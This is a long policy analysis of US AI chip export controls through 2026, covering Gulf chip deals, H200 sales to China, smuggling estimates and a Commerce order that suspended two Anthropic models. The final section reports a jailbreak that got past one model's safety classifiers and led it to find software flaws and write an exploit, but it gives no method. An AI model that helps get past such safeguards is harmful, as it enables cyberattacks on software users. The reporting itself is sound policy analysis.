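G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, tested the idea of trading chips for security promises before the United States and the United Arab Emirates signed anything on compute. American officials had worried about its links to China, and the company began to remove Chinese hardware and sell its Chinese investments. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president joined G42's board. The companies also signed a binding assurance agreement, developed with both governments, that committed G42 to comply with American trade and security rules and to know its customers. Microsoft's president later told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke the agreement. Enforcement would therefore have depended partly on Microsoft acting against its own business partner.

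Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, the same week that BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule. He and the UAE's president announced a site in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use 5 gigawatts, more than sixteen times the power of Colossus in 2025. The UAE promised to align its national security rules further with American ones, including on diversion. Reuters reported a preliminary plan for the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia promised Humain, a new state-owned AI company, a first delivery of 18,000 chips.

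The approvals were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized exports to G42 and Humain of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), the UAE accepted security conditions in return for American technology, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and agreed to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. The newest Blackwells use up to 1,400 watts each, so 35,000 of them would need a site of about 100 megawatts, half the capacity of the 200-megawatt first phase planned for Abu Dhabi.

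An authorization sets the maximum number of chips a company may receive, but it may receive fewer or receive them much later. In November 2025 Microsoft said it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips at its UAE sites under Biden-era licenses, and that the Commerce Department had approved the equivalent of 60,400 more in September. Those chips belong to Microsoft, so the first large deliveries under American licenses went mainly to an American operator.

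In early 2026 BIS considered a similar exchange for the whole world. According to press reports that Fudan University collected, a draft rule would have sorted buyers by the number of Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, that they wanted:

| Size of purchase | Requirement in the draft |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | License exception, with checks on the customer |
| 1,000 to 200,000 chips | Approval from the US government before a license application |
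| Over 200,000 chips | Security assurances from the host government, and investment in American AI |

Chipmakers' shares fell when the draft leaked. The Commerce Department said that any new rule would not resemble Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework, and the administration withdrew the draft in March. However, the draft's lowest tier was close to Biden's low-volume exception. A thousand Blackwells have a combined TPP of about 36 million, and Biden's exception allowed 26.9 million a year.

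The largest Gulf agreement came on 23 November 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets a limit of 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for QAI, Qatar's state-owned AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centers that American companies run there. The conditions cover physical access, remote access and know-your-customer checks, and BIS is to monitor compliance. The economic partnership mentioned in the announcement, worth at least $1.2 trillion, dates from May 2025. The Qatari account in Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* gave no financial commitments, locations or timetable for the new documents.

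The total in the Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) combines a company's plan for Israel with a limit for Qatar agreed between governments. Nvidia's partners plan to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030.

The Diffusion Rule would have allowed similar amounts. If a Blackwell has a TPP of 36,000, the 2025 approval for G42 comes to 1.26 billion TPP, well above the old national cap of 790 million but below the limit of 1.58 billion for a validated company in one country by the end of 2025. QAI's 100,000 chips would come to 3.6 billion, against a limit of 5.06 billion for 2027. The 200,000 chips for American operators equal about 455,000 H100s. Several large cloud companies together could have placed that many in Qatar without any of them exceeding 7% of its own total.

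Under Biden's rule, a company got chips by applying to BIS and meeting published standards. A Gulf company now depends on a deal between its government and Washington, in which investment has counted as well as security. The new agreements also count chips rather than TPP, at least in the public announcements, so if QAI buys most of its chips in 2028, they could be several times as powerful as the Blackwells in this calculation. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's guide, notes that the November 2026 rule still requires licenses for advanced chips going to the UAE, except in deals that involve only preapproved companies.

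### The attacks of March 2026

The Gulf conditions are meant to stop chips or computing time from reaching China. Drone strikes in March 2026 on two Amazon data centers in the UAE and near a third in Bahrain showed that such sites are also vulnerable to physical attack. Amazon confirmed damage at all three, including to the power supply, and advised customers to move their work to other regions. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, attributes the attacks to Iran and says they were meant to complicate military operations and to undermine the Gulf states' plans to reduce their dependence on oil by investing in AI.

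The building program continued after the strikes, and eight months later Washington approved the Qatari deal, with a limit more than eight times G42's. However, the strikes showed a weakness in the standard design. Having American companies run two-thirds of the chips makes Chinese buyers less likely to get them, but it gives an enemy of the United States more reason to attack the buildings. The published conditions for Qatar cover who can enter a site or log in, but not air defense or who would pay for damage. Chatham House advises companies to agree with governments and armed forces in advance on who is responsible for what in a crisis.

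Cloud companies usually divide a region into several separate sites so that a fire or power cut at one does not interrupt the service. Amazon's customers in the UAE could not rely on this when drones hit two sites in the same attack, so they needed a copy in another country.

### Programs in the EU, Britain and China

The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories" in February 2025. It wants up to five sites, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Under its later proposal, the EU would pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, member states would at least match that, and private investors would cover the rest. Five sites would give the EU's 27 countries about 500,000 chips in total, while the American agreement with Qatar allows that country up to 300,000. Europe's largest completed public AI system at the end of 2025 was JUPITER, a German supercomputer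 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

In June 2026 the EU also published its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. A&O Shearman reports that the act aims to triple data-center capacity in five to seven years through common permitting rules, priority for strategic projects and some funding. Public bodies would have to assess sovereignty risks when they choose a cloud service. Tripling capacity in that time would require growth of 17% to 25% a year. The firm also cites a research forecast that global investment in the largest data centers will grow by 28% a year over the next decade. Spending and capacity are different measures, but these figures suggest that Europe might struggle to keep its present share even if it met the target.

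The British government has put less public money into data center buildings. In its AI Growth Zones, data centers get help with planning and grid connections, and in some regions cheaper electricity. Each zone is supposed to have access to at least 500 megawatts by 2030. Private companies pay for the data centers, and Microsoft, Google and Nvidia have made many of the large promises under an agreement with the United States. The government has also set aside up to £2 billion for public compute by 2030. Its main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips.

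China spends more and attaches stricter conditions. The third phase of its national chip fund, which began in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The *Financial Times* reported that some provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centers using domestic chips, which need more power for the same work.

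| | Main public money | Capacity built | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €20 billion fund for gigafactories, together with private money | JUPITER: about 24,000 Nvidia chips | Sovereignty checks for public cloud buyers (proposed) |
| United Kingdom | Up to £2 billion for public compute by 2030 | Isambard-AI: 5,448 Nvidia chips | Sites must have enough power to become Growth Zones |
| China | 344 billion yuan for the chip industry | About 10% of world AI compute, public and private | Domestic chips in state-funded data centers |

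The columns are not directly comparable, because China's money goes mostly to chip factories, while its share of compute includes chips that private companies bought from Nvidia. Announced funding is also a poor guide to results. The British figure is small, but Isambard-AI was running by July 2025, when the gigafactories were still at the proposal stage.

### Does American compute bind its buyers to American rules?

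Trump's officials argue for exporting more on the grounds that a country that builds on American chips, models and security standards will not build on Huawei's. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* describes Huawei and other Chinese companies as expanding quickly in Europe and Latin America. The Fudan University analysis largely accepts that the American method can work, though it regards the result as domination. It describes buyers opening their data centers to American inspectors, disclosing their customers and getting used to Nvidia's programming tools. A Chinese university has its own reasons to warn other countries about American power, but events in the Gulf support part of its account. G42 gave up Chinese equipment before it received American chips in large numbers, and the UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to Washington's. Qatar joined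 Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, in January 2026, ten months before its chip agreement.

In each of these cases Washington could refuse a license. A Malaysian company that needed no license after the Diffusion Rule lapsed did not have to accept the conditions that G42 accepted. Nvidia's tools may still make it expensive for such a company to switch to Huawei, but that gives leverage to Nvidia, not directly to the American government.

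The bond also weakens after delivery, because Washington can withhold the next shipment but chips already in Doha would keep working for years. It depends on inspections too, and BIS has many more sites to watch than before.

The exports program offers weaker evidence. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the program should serve as economic statecraft and not just approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The call for proposals partly addresses this problem by favoring markets where American support could decide a contest with a Chinese supplier. But it also lets officials choose packages for any other market, and a pre-set consortium need not name a buyer, so when Commerce chose the 33 groups, it could not know whether its help would change any particular sale. A fair test would compare the contracts that selected groups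 win against Chinese bidders with those that American companies outside the program win.

### Do national programs make countries less dependent?

Government-owned supercomputers reduce some kinds of dependence on the United States but not others. Public ownership and local administrators help a government resist American demands for data, and the owner can decide which researchers get time on the machines. JUPITER and Isambard-AI both run on Nvidia hardware, so neither reduces dependence on American chip designers. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips would make Europe a larger customer of the same companies and leave it more exposed if Washington stopped licensing chip exports.

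A mixed supply would reduce this risk, but it has drawbacks. Chatham House describes a "sovereignty premium", in which companies that choose local suppliers may have to accept less advanced technology, and says that moving from an established system can create new security problems. It also notes that companies can diversify without replacing everything. A hospital could keep an American cloud service for most work and maintain a tested local backup for the records it needs every day. That would protect it from a sudden cutoff at much lower cost than a national supercomputer, though it would not help a developer that needs tens of thousands of chips at once.

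China's stricter policy requires state-funded data centers to use domestic chips, which gives Chinese designers a market and lets the country keep adding compute even if the United States blocks every sale. But these chips are weaker and less efficient than American ones, which private Chinese developers still smuggle in and rent access to abroad. European governments could not easily copy the policy, because Europe has no AI chip supplier comparable to Huawei. Until it does, a European program can change who owns and runs the machines more easily than who makes the chips.

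## 2026: conditional chip sales to China, and whether the controls work

China's private AI developers still want Nvidia's chips, mainly for training models. During 2025 the Trump administration went from blocking sales of the better ones to allowing some in exchange for a share of the revenue. Few of these chips had reached mainland China by November 2026, as much because of the Chinese government as the US government.

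### From the H20 to the H200

When BIS began requiring a license to sell the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, in April 2025, the company disclosed a $5.5 billion charge (RTTNews, *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders*, 2026). Three months later the administration reversed course and assured Nvidia that it could ship H20s again (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

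By then Beijing had turned against the H20. According to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026), Chinese authorities had summoned Nvidia in July to discuss alleged tracking and remote-control risks. Chinese companies bought few of the chips.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. The H200 has the H100's processor with larger and faster memory, so its TPP is also 15,832, nearly seven times the H20's. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes officials who had come to think that bans were speeding up China's own chip development. They hoped to slow it by selling an older chip while withholding the newer Blackwell and Rubin generations.

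Press reports also said that White House officials had judged Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system to be as good as Nvidia's NVL72. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2025) questioned the assessments behind the decision. Huawei's system links 384 chips and Nvidia's 72, so if the two perform equally, each Huawei chip delivers less than a fifth of the performance of an Nvidia chip. China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but only if it can manufacture and power them.

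### The rule of 15 January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth.

| | Nvidia H200 | AMD MI325X | Nvidia Blackwell B200 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | about 20,900 | about 36,000 | below 21,000 |
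| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 4,800 | 6,000 | 8,000 | below 6,500 |
| Review for a sale to China | Case by case | Case by case | Presumption of denial | |

The TPP limit is more than four times the 4,800 at which a chip needs a license, and just above the TPP of AMD's chip. BIS also requires that the chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Nvidia therefore can't design another special version for China, like the H800 and the H20, to sell under this policy.

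An exporter may send China no more than 50% of the total TPP it has shipped to American customers in the same chip, counted from the chip's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had sold 900,000 H200s in the United States, it could export 450,000. China can therefore get at most a third of the two countries' combined supply. This is a stricter limit than Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes, which is that at least half of the supply stays with American buyers. The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity needed for American customers.

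An independent laboratory must test a sample from every shipment and confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee.

The exporter must describe how the Chinese buyer protects its building and checks its own customers, and confirm that no military or intelligence user will get access to the chips, even by remote login. If the buyer rents out computing time, BIS wants a list of the expected remote users in China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran. Such a buyer may not share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application unless BIS agrees.

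Even if an application meets every condition, BIS and the other agencies still review it on its merits and can refuse it. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated that the extra paperwork would take 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes each. That estimate looks low for an application with nine certifications. Nvidia later said that review and licensing had taken more than half a year.

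The lab can confirm what a chip is when it leaves, but most of the conditions on the buyer depend on the buyer's word.

### How the government collects its 25%

US law limits what the government can charge exporters for licenses. The Constitution forbids taxes or duties on goods exported from a state, and the Supreme Court held in 1998 that the government may charge exporters only a fee that matches the services they use. The Export Control Reform Act separately bars fees for license applications. The 15% share of H20 revenue could be challenged on both grounds, and Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that the government had not published a regulation to put it into effect.

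On 14 January 2026 the White House imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. According to Morgan Lewis, the tariff exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups, public bodies and most other domestic uses. It therefore applies mainly to chips shipped through the United States on their way to China.

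BIS offers case-by-case review of Nvidia H200 exports to China only if the chips ship from the United States. Applications to ship them from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The chips therefore go from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays the duty and the lab takes its sample, and then on to China.

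The duty is a percentage of the chip's declared value on import, which may differ from its sale price. If Nvidia imported a chip at $20,000 and sold it in China for $30,000, the government would collect $5,000, or about 17% of the sale price.

The Constitution allows import duties, so the tariff is much safer in court than the H20 arrangement, though not beyond challenge. A judge could decide that the duty is really an export tax, because the chips enter the country only to satisfy an export rule. It is also hard to see how importing chips that stay only for testing threatens American security. The government can reply that the duty applies to the import whatever the owner does next, and that the president may choose which imports to exempt. The question may never reach a judge, because the companies with the clearest right to sue are those that pay the duty, and they need licenses from the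 government.

Congress has objected more on security grounds. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would write a license requirement for certain chips into law, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

### Licenses granted, chips delivered

The numbers shrank at each step between the American application and the Chinese data center.

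| Stage | H200s and equivalents |
|---|---|
| Requested by Nvidia and AMD, to 11 May 2026 | more than 3.4 million |
| Approved by BIS, to 11 May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Approved by Beijing for three companies to buy, January 2026 | more than 400,000 |
| Delivered to the mainland, to early November 2026 | about 10,000 each for several companies |

WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) summarizes the House committee report that is the source of the American figures. Measured by TPP, the approved chips equal at least 880,000 H100s, nearly as much compute as Epoch estimates Chinese owners had at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled or rented chips. The buyers included Alibaba (75,000), Tencent and its subsidiaries (150,000) and Baidu (43,000). The Pentagon has identified all three as having ties to the Chinese military, but its list is separate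 from the export rules' definition of a military user, so a company on it can still qualify for a license.

Beijing sent mixed signals in January. Customs officials told agents that H200s could not enter the country, The Star reported, but the authorities also gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to buy more than 400,000 in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026). By mid-May BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, but none had received any. A source told Reuters that buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). In July a US official called H200 exports "minimal".

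Deliveries began that summer. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, approves each purchase separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each, enough to train a large model but about 5% of what the three companies had permission to buy in January. Officials wanted the companies to train models on the H200s and run finished models on Chinese chips.

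Beijing does not want its companies to depend on American suppliers again, and it reportedly fears hidden vulnerabilities in the chips. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* links that fear to the chips' passage through the United States, where Washington can test them and collect its duty. This route has therefore made the chips less welcome in China.

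Many of the remaining chips may be in Hong Kong. American export rules treat the city as part of China, but it has its own customs border with the mainland, so Nvidia can deliver chips there under its license before Beijing decides whether to let them into the mainland. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports a stockpile of about 600,000 H200s, citing two anonymous sources. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this figure covers all licensed products of the H200's generation. Even at $20,000 each, 600,000 chips would have cost $12 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales or the sources' figure is too high.

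On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and left them out of its sales forecast. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had left the company the week before. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* describes him as the loudest advocate of exports to China. Three days after Nvidia's announcement, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that Trump had suggested Nvidia might sell Blackwells to China in two or three years.

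Chinese companies have also been buying weaker chips that comply with the export rules. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. That total is more than fourteen times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter, so the H200 figures alone are a poor measure of how much American hardware China is buying.

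### What the measurements show

Epoch AI's customs-based estimate, the broadest measure, puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 10%. The American share has grown since 2024, as one would expect if the controls worked, but American cloud companies also spent much more on data centers over those years, and Beijing itself kept chips out in 2026. The shares alone are not enough to tell how much each of these contributed. China's share also depends on whether the analyst counts the Hong Kong stockpile, which, if real, equals about 3% of all the AI compute that vendors had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

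Sales records miss smuggled chips, so analysts usually estimate their number by extrapolating from press reports, court papers and offers on the resale market. A 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch's estimate for the whole period through 2025 is also imprecise, with the top of its range more than five times the bottom.

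*5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for using mobile networks against chip smuggling, cites a report that allows a rough check on Epoch's estimate: $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached forbidden destinations in three months of 2025. CNA's resale prices imply that an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 in China in late 2025, so $1 billion would have bought about 27,000 chips. Three years at that pace would bring in about 320,000, near the bottom of Epoch's range. The pace was surely not constant, and many of the chips may have been Blackwells, which cost more but also count for more.

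Some chips may have reached Chinese companies without being smuggled, and a count of smuggled chips would miss them. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) writes that in May 2026 the Commerce Department acknowledged a gap created by its abrupt suspension of the Diffusion Rule. The suspension had let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a license for over a year, although the older license requirements for Chinese-owned companies were supposed to continue.

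Prosecutions provide the most detailed evidence of smuggling, but also the least complete. In August 2025 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with sending Nvidia chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia over almost three years. On 1 October 2026 officers arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business. According to *5G CATS*, the indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers reached China through Singapore and Malaysia with false paperwork about the final user. In both cases investigators reconstructed the alleged routes from shipping and payment records, months or years afterwards. A rise in cases could mean more smuggling or just more investigators.

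Suspicions that have not led to charges are even harder to use as evidence. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that gives Chinese firms access to Nvidia chips, is under US investigation over possible diversion. It denied such exports, saying there was "no evidence" of them (*Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, The Korea Times, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that his department and three other agencies had wanted Megaspeed on an export control list for months, but that the decision was Commerce's. Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that in July the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee complained that Commerce had added no Chinese company to such a list since October 2025. Because the list depends so much on disputes between departments, it is a poor measure of how much diversion there is.

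A newer method looks for traces of the training hardware in a model's weights. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, which suggest that their developers trained them on Blackwells. If the method holds up, it could show which chips a developer used without a data center inspection, but not where those chips were. Until November 2026 a Chinese developer could often rent Blackwells abroad legally, and training on them would presumably leave the same patterns.

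Chinese chip production is the least certain of these figures. The most quoted estimate, that Huawei has capacity for about 750,000 AI chips this year, comes from a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. If 384 Huawei chips match 72 Blackwells, that capacity would equal only about 140,000 Blackwells. Liang reportedly wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model, received 16,000, and expected the shortage to last about three years. However, he had reason to blame any delay on his suppliers when talking to investors.

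Policymakers care most about how far Chinese models trail American ones. Epoch estimated early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen, by comparing when each country's best model first reached the same score on an index of many tests. The data begin after the first controls, so they don't show how large the gap was before. Chinese developers can also train on the answers of American models, which narrows the gap without more chips, and some of them used American chips that the controls were supposed to keep from them. A seven-month gap is therefore consistent with the controls having failed or having delayed China by a year or more.

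### Delay or substitution

Supporters argue that the controls buy time. The House Select Committee on China's *US Winning the AI Race Against Weak Chinese Chip Sector* calls them "highly effective" and says they have driven China to increasingly desperate illegal purchases. Market prices also suggest that Nvidia's chips are hard to replace. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. DeepSeek reportedly tried several times to train a model on Huawei chips before going back to Nvidia's.

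The delay should also grow if the limits stay where they are. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) finds that the computing and memory performance of Nvidia's chips have grown rapidly. The H200 is already two generations behind Rubin.

Critics of the controls, most prominently Nvidia, argue that a ban gives Chinese designers a captive market. Nvidia had about 95% of China's advanced chip market before the restrictions tightened, and Huang told investors in 2026 that its share had fallen to zero. Since 2022 Chinese companies have put more money and engineers into their own accelerators, and customers who have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia. On this view, the controls give the United States a few years' lead but help create a competitor.

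FDD argues the reverse, that limited sales of American chips give Beijing time by relieving China's shortage while Chinese manufacturers catch up.

The events of 2026 count against the simplest version of the substitution argument. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing restricted purchases and told companies to use Chinese chips where possible, so removing an American ban does not by itself restore demand for American chips. Critics can answer that the bans of 2022 to 2025 taught Beijing not to rely on a supplier whose sales another government can block. But China had been subsidizing its chip industry since at least 2014, so some of the substitution would have happened anyway.

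The two cases differ on what limits Chinese production. If Huawei could make more chips but lacks buyers, every H200 that enters China takes an order from it, which slows China's chip industry. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, an H200 adds to China's total compute without reducing Huawei's sales. Liang's account and the resale prices suggest that Huawei is currently in the second situation, which favors the controls in the short run. The longer-run effect is unsettled, because unfilled orders also encourage investors to build factories.

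To tell whether the controls or Beijing's own policy drives substitution, a researcher would need the order backlogs, factory use and equipment spending of Chinese chipmakers for the quarters around each policy change: the H20 ban of April 2025, its reversal that July, the January 2026 rule and Nvidia's halt in November. If spending rose after each restriction and fell after each opening, the controls would be driving substitution. Steady spending would suggest that Beijing's policy drives substitution and that the controls mostly reduce China's compute. The H200s in Hong Kong could provide a cleaner test. If Beijing let in several hundred thousand of them at once and Huawei's backlog did not shrink, the case that the controls drive substitution would be much weaker.

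## June to October 2026: the government intervenes in access to AI models

After BIS dropped its control on model weights in May 2025, its AI controls dealt almost entirely with chips. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreigner could use two of its finished models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a license. Anthropic took both models offline worldwide that evening, and most users waited about 18 days to get access back.

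### Strained relations before the release

Anthropic's Mythos models can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. When the company introduced the first one in April, it gave access only to a small group of American companies so that they could fix their software before attackers found the flaws. The program, Project Glasswing, grew quickly. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials approved 111 more organizations, many of them abroad, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it ended a telecommunications company's access soon after the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, was already pressing for emergency export controls before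 the June release.

Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court. The military had wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labeling the company a "supply chain risk".

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and only Glasswing partners could use it. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

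By Thursday, researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

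Accounts of Friday, 12 June, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. According to a Politico report relayed by the Korean news site Digital Today, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to the phone after 75 minutes. About six senior officials then took part in three calls with him.

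Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. From then on, Anthropic needed a license to give any foreign person access to either model. This applied in every country and to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic's engineers reached Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) quotes a US official as saying that the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, found the company's first fixes inadequate. On 26 June Lutnick let selected institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that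 the list had more than 100 institutions, all American. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed offline.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

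### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Lutnick gave no reason in his letter of 12 June, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the fullest public explanation that week. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model. He described the export control as a last resort.

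Anthropic accepted that Amazon had bypassed the safeguards but disputed that this mattered much. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws, which revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

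The outside evidence mostly supports Anthropic's account of what this jailbreak exposed. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to it. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. But Anthropic ran the published comparisons itself and gave Moussouris the report. An official told Axios that the government had run its own tests but did not describe the results.

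Officials may also have worried less about what Amazon had found than about what a better jailbreak would let users do. One told Axios that other companies' models did not match Mythos. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that gives access to a wide range of a model's hacking abilities, which would do more harm with a stronger model. This risk is a good reason to test models before release, but a weaker reason to recall one over a jailbreak that, as far as the published tests show, gave users nothing new.

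Governments and developers have no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion.

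### What the letter relied on

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, as BIS had done to stop license-free sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. Such a letter is private and takes effect at once, with no comment period. Anthropic risked civil and criminal penalties if it ignored this one.

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act authorizes interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some basis for the military-intelligence concern, but it knows of no precedent for using these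 grounds to restrict every foreigner in every country.

### Is answering a foreigner's prompt an export?

American export law covers "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use something. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Model weights fit this definition of technology fairly well. But Anthropic's weights stay on its servers, so a control on them would affect some of its foreign employees but not ordinary customers. To cover customers, the government has to treat the use of a model as a release or export of technology.

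BIS's earlier positions make it difficult to treat access to Fable as an export. Someone who sends Fable a prompt gets an answer and never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked it. In November BIS wrote its own rule on remote access to chips.

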